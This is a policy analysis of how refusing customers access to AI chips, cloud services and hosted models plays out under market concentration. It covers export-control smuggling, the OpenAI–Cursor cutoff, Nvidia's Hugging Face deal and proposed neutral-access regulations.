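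Epoch AI's ratio can illustrate the problem. Suppose Chinese companies got 100 units of computing power legally or from Chinese factories, and 25 more from smugglers. For that same amount of smuggling, the controls cut their supply in half if they would have obtained 250 units without any controls, but by only about 4 per cent if they would have obtained 130.

Resellers' prices suggest that refusal does little to make hosted models more expensive. Willison reports that resellers offer large discounts, whereas they should be able to charge more than the official price if restricted customers had trouble getting access. Some can offer discounts because they obtained their accounts dishonestly, and others may be selling a cheaper model under a famous model's name.

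Buying access through a reseller has drawbacks for the customer. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their audit, four of the 17 services had shut down. A reseller can also read what passes through its servers. A student may not mind these problems, but a bank would be reluctant to send confidential files through an anonymous seller, and a hospital could not safely rely on a model that fails most of a medical exam.

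The evidence of delay is stronger for chips. Tencent expects the remote-access rule to delay its next models, and Chinese companies have made considerable efforts to use Nvidia chips abroad. A company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of connected chips for months, so it must use suppliers large enough for BIS to find and penalise. But Megaspeed's imports show that even purchases worth billions of dollars can continue for years before BIS acts.

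Refusal also has a drawback that grows with time. The US-China Business Council, which ran the August survey, says that licensing delays have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, often to Chinese competitors. Those competitors can spend the money on better products. A refusal that delays Chinese developers by a year may achieve little if it also means they stop needing American chips sooner.

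A developer that distills a model by collecting millions of its answers has to make enough requests for the seller to notice. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax doing this before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could close the accounts, but MiniMax would still have the answers it had already collected.

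## Does it help if a few firms control access?

A refused customer has fewer alternatives when a handful of firms control the supply. Those firms can also refuse competitors or shut out millions of people by mistake. How much control they have differs between chips, clouds and models.

### Who controls access now

Three American companies receive about three fifths of the world's spending on cloud services. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon had 26 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4 per cent each. These figures include ordinary storage and databases. AI-specific services are about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so the shares for AI computing alone could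 be quite different.

The size of Nvidia's lead in AI chips depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at roughly 90 per cent. The higher figure probably excludes many of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

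Two investors' estimates both show Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leading the market for hosted models, but differ on which is first. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in December that Anthropic had 40 per cent of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. A survey in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56 per cent. Each investor partly owns the company its figures favour, Menlo through an investment in Anthropic and a16z through one in OpenAI.

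Outside China, Hugging Face is clearly the largest site that hosts model files, although nobody appears to publish market shares for such sites. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models.

### Are smaller cloud firms changing this?

Smaller AI cloud providers, known as neoclouds, took in 9 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Their growth has so far barely reduced the combined market share of the three largest cloud providers. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts that share at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025. It was back to about 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

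The fall is also very recent. The shares listed in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) add up to 63 per cent, although the article gives the total as 67 per cent.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, which gives more weight to large companies. For the three largest clouds, the sums in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 were:

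29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410

26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293

Adding the smaller companies would raise the second figure by less than 100. The market's score is therefore well below 1,800, the level at which US authorities call a market highly concentrated. Most of the drop came from Amazon losing market share, partly to Google. In the same calculation for AI computing power, Nvidia's share alone would contribute at least 3,600.

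Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated until at least the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power in the last quarter of that year, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures include chips the companies use themselves rather than rent out, and they don't cover growth in 2026.

The newcomers may be less independent than their number suggests. ABI Research's *Key Trends Reshaping the Neocloud Market in 2026* warns that neoclouds depend heavily on the largest cloud companies as customers for their capacity. Most also buy from Nvidia, whose sellers have already made neoclouds turn away Chinese customers. SpaceX and Anthropic, which also entered Synergy's top ten in 2026, develop AI models themselves. Synergy expects some of the newcomers to merge or be bought.

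### Why concentration could help

Epoch AI estimates that five companies account for most of the world's AI computing power. A regulator can supervise five companies more closely than five hundred. Large companies also have compliance departments, and customer records are kept in fewer places when there are fewer companies.

Large companies also have more to lose, though not necessarily from fines. Microsoft paid about $3.3 million in a 2023 settlement over sales to sanctioned customers. Its Azure cloud takes in that much in about 13 minutes, at the rate reported for the third quarter of 2026. The threat of losing government contracts or future chip deliveries gives a company of that size a much stronger reason to comply.

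Concentration also leaves refused customers with fewer alternatives. In the earlier illustration, a customer's chance of finding a willing provider was 14 per cent with three providers and 64 per cent with 20.

Market shares are a poor guide to this last advantage because they measure where customers buy now, not where they could go if refused. Renting 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost about $6.6 million a quarter. A cloud company with 1 per cent of the market takes in about 250 times that, so it could easily serve a restricted customer, even though the three largest companies receive most of the world's spending. Concentration is much more useful for controlling chips, because the smaller clouds also have to buy them from the few companies that sell them.

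### Refusing rivals in the name of safety

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought for a reported 60 billion dollars (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. It wanted Cursor so that it could compete with coding products such as OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

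OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a different reason for the refusal, which is that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated its terms of service. OpenAI also felt more responsible for how customers would use its forthcoming model, Astra. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

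OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to withhold newer models in the meantime. That gave Cursor 76 days. OpenAI would hardly have waited so long if it had feared immediate harm, so it was evidently more worried about future models or future breaches.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor turns access to models into a competitive tool and strengthens Codex. It also notes that programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API accounts. This is consistent with OpenAI wanting either more control over users or a competitive advantage, because it can check and suspend people who have accounts with it and also gains them as direct customers.

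A better test would be whether OpenAI has kept supplying a company that has a similar record but doesn't compete with it. OpenAI hasn't published the information outsiders would need to check this. Its contractual grounds look sound, but it might not have used them against a customer that wasn't a rival.

Developers sometimes openly restrict access for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, another programming tool, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through.

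Cloud companies have more complicated interests. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and they sell its models while developing competing ones. Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use, so a cloud company may own shares in a developer, rent it chips, sell its models and compete with it. Amazon had all four relationships with Anthropic when its chief executive told US officials about the flaw in Fable 5. Published accounts do not show that it meant to harm Anthropic, and as an investor it stood to lose if Anthropic suffered.

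These ties can also make a provider too willing to serve a customer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Microsoft has to decide whether to refuse a customer that looks suspicious, and only Microsoft now loses income if it does.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face creates a similar conflict, because Nvidia would own both the leading chip business and the main site for downloading models. Nvidia puts the price at 12.93 billion dollars, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date.

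Nvidia promises that users will be able to choose their models, clouds and chips, and that Hugging Face will support every model builder. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that an Nvidia vice-president argued the site can only grow if developers trust it. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue says he wants to keep it neutral, according to DW.

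Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the promise, because a popular site for free models increases demand for its chips. But it could still favour itself without refusing anyone access. Fortune (2026) describes the worry that developers will design models for Nvidia's chips if those models are the easiest to launch on the site. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that hardware neutrality will be the main issue when American and European authorities review the deal.

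Users can leave Hugging Face, at least in principle. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the company's software library downloads from its own site by default, but a programmer can change that setting, as many people in China do to reach copies of the site. However, Nvidia's promises are only statements in a blog post, and none gives users who are refused access a right to an explanation or an appeal.

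### Resisting the regulator

A firm that a government depends on can bargain over the rules. Nvidia publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the new administration dropped it four months later, although nobody has shown that Nvidia's opposition was the deciding factor. In 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang joined Delangue and the heads of more than twenty other companies in urging the government to support open models instead of restricting them, according to Fortune (2026).

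Large companies have been much more obedient once a government gives a direct order. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than five hours after receiving the Commerce Secretary's letter, although it thought the order was wrong. Chip sellers refused more customers than the remote-access rule required. These few cases suggest that size helps firms shape rules more than it helps them disobey. A regulator that depends on large firms' advice may still write rules that only those firms can meet. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises this risk for government review of new models, which could end up letting only a few through.

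A firm's ability to resist government demands can be good for its customers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance partly because it had other customers. A small cloud company with one large government contract would find it harder to refuse, and it might also hand over customer records without contesting the request.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

A calculation shows the difference between the average harm from mistakes and the worst case. Suppose 100 million people use a service, and each provider has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of wrongly cutting off all its users.

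- With one provider, the expected number of people cut off is 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 a year.
- With 20 equal providers, it is 20 × 0.001 × 5 million, which is also 100,000 a year.

The average number of people cut off each year is the same, but a mistake by the single provider cuts off all 100 million at once and leaves them with no other provider to turn to. With 20 providers, there is about a 2 per cent chance of at least one mistake each year, and each mistake cuts off 5 million people, who can try the other 19.

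The usual reply is that a large company can afford better checks. If the single provider made a tenth as many mistakes, it would cut off an average of 10,000 people a year instead of 100,000. That reduction could make the risk acceptable for a shopping site, but not for hospitals that cannot work without the service. Railway had spread its work over several clouds and still lost service when Google suspended it, so a customer also needs to check that its backup doesn't depend on the provider it is meant to replace.

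The Fable 5 order wasn't this kind of mistake, because Anthropic cut off everyone deliberately, but it had the same effect on customers. Those who had another developer's model ready lost much less.

### Driving customers to substitutes

The customers who leave after a refusal include many who were never refused. A company might compare the yearly cost of a substitute with the loss it expects from being cut off. If a cut-off would cost it 50 million dollars and a substitute costs an extra 1 million a year, it should switch when the yearly chance of a cut-off, *p*, satisfies:

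50 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 2 per cent

A publicised refusal can raise many companies' estimates of *p* at once. A refusal under a clear rule should have less effect on other companies, because they can see that the rule doesn't apply to them. An unexplained refusal gives every customer a reason to worry.

European governments and companies have become more interested in local clouds since the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and Nayara were cut off in 2025. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would grow from about $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026.

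These figures don't show how much of the spending refusals caused. Customers also worry about American surveillance and data protection law, and some began switching before the refusals. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in 2025, but it had decided to replace the software before the court's prosecutor lost his account. Some of the spending may also go to American companies. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026 to win customers who want more local control, though Amazon must still obey US law.

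Market shares have changed little so far. Synergy estimated in July 2025 that European providers had about 15 per cent of their home market, roughly unchanged since 2022 but down from 29 per cent in 2017. In its worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2026, the German company SAP is the only European firm with a share of around 1 per cent or more. The Commission's six-year budget for sovereign services is less than Amazon's cloud revenue for half a day.

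The European companies Nebius and Nscale are among the fastest-growing neoclouds, but both have large contracts with Microsoft, so their growth is weak evidence that Europeans are leaving American clouds. They also use Nvidia's chips, so moving to them protects a European customer better against a refusal by Microsoft than against one by the US government.

Chinese companies have moved further because they have been refused more often and have larger domestic suppliers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting part of their chip budgets to local products. The June order may have broadened interest in such efforts. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see the United States limit access to leading models have a strong incentive to develop their own or find less restrictive partners.

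Companies also replace Nvidia's chips for reasons other than refusal. Large cloud companies design their own mainly to save money and suit their own work. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, with custom chip shipments growing almost three times as fast as sales of general AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the custom chips for all five of the largest cloud companies. If custom chips take market share from Nvidia, its customers will have more designs to choose from, but TSMC will still be a chokepoint.

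Defenders of refusal can answer that substitutes take years to build, and that delay is often the goal. This is convincing for advanced chips but much less so for email or storage. It also assumes that governments save refusal for important cases. Each refusal over a minor dispute persuades customers to start building substitutes early, which shortens the delay a government can cause in a more serious dispute later.

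### Four ways to limit the problem

Governments could keep some benefits of concentration while restricting how the largest firms use their market power. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these designs on AI providers.

| Design | Refusing rivals | Resisting the regulator | Large mistakes | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral access rules | Helps a lot | Little effect | Helps if customers get notice | Helps some |
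| Separate decision-maker | Helps a lot | Little effect | Helps if it can restore service | Helps some |
| Public list of refused customers | Helps some | Helps some | Could make them worse | Depends on how the state uses it |
| Duties that grow with size | Little effect alone | Helps some | Helps if it includes appeals | Little effect |

Neutral access rules would require a powerful provider to publish its grounds for refusal and apply them equally to rivals and other customers. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes comparable duties on "gatekeepers", and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers. Under such rules, OpenAI would have had to show that it would treat a customer with SpaceX's record the same way if that customer were not a rival. A provider might keep serving a suspicious customer for fear of a lawsuit.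 Lawmakers could allow immediate suspension on security grounds and require the provider to produce its evidence afterwards.

The EU's Data Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers. Providers have to help customers switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it. This makes customers less dependent on any one provider, but it also helps a customer that expects to be refused access.

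A separate decision-maker would take the choice to refuse a competitor away from the people who benefit from refusing. Britain tried something similar in telecoms in 2017, when BT agreed to run its network through Openreach, a legally separate company with its own board and a duty to treat BT's competitors equally. A model developer could let a team outside its sales and product divisions make the final decision on refusing a competitor, and let an outside reviewer restore service. The reviewer would need access to confidential evidence, and the internal team would still belong to the same company.

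With a public list, a government body decides which customers no provider may serve. Small providers then have the same information as Microsoft, and a listed company at least knows whom to challenge. But the body that keeps the list may act late or for disputed reasons. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped supplying it, and in 2025 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor for reasons that European governments reject. A wrong entry also excludes a customer from every provider at once. SpaceX would not be on such a list, so OpenAI would have to defend its decision on Cursor itself.

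The fourth design would impose more requirements on larger providers. The EU's Digital Services Act already puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A cloud law could require every provider to check names against sanctions lists, and only the largest to explain refusals, hear appeals and pay for outside audits. Heim and colleagues expect the narrow scope of their scheme to limit the harm to competition, but they acknowledge that American and British authorities were already examining ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

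If every duty depended on a provider's size, restricted customers would have a reason to use small providers, which could still rent them 1,000 H100s. It makes more sense to base identity checks on how much computing a customer wants, and to base duties to explain and reconsider refusals on how many people depend on the provider. A small cloud provider with one very large customer would then have to verify that customer's identity but wouldn't need an appeals process on the scale of Amazon's.
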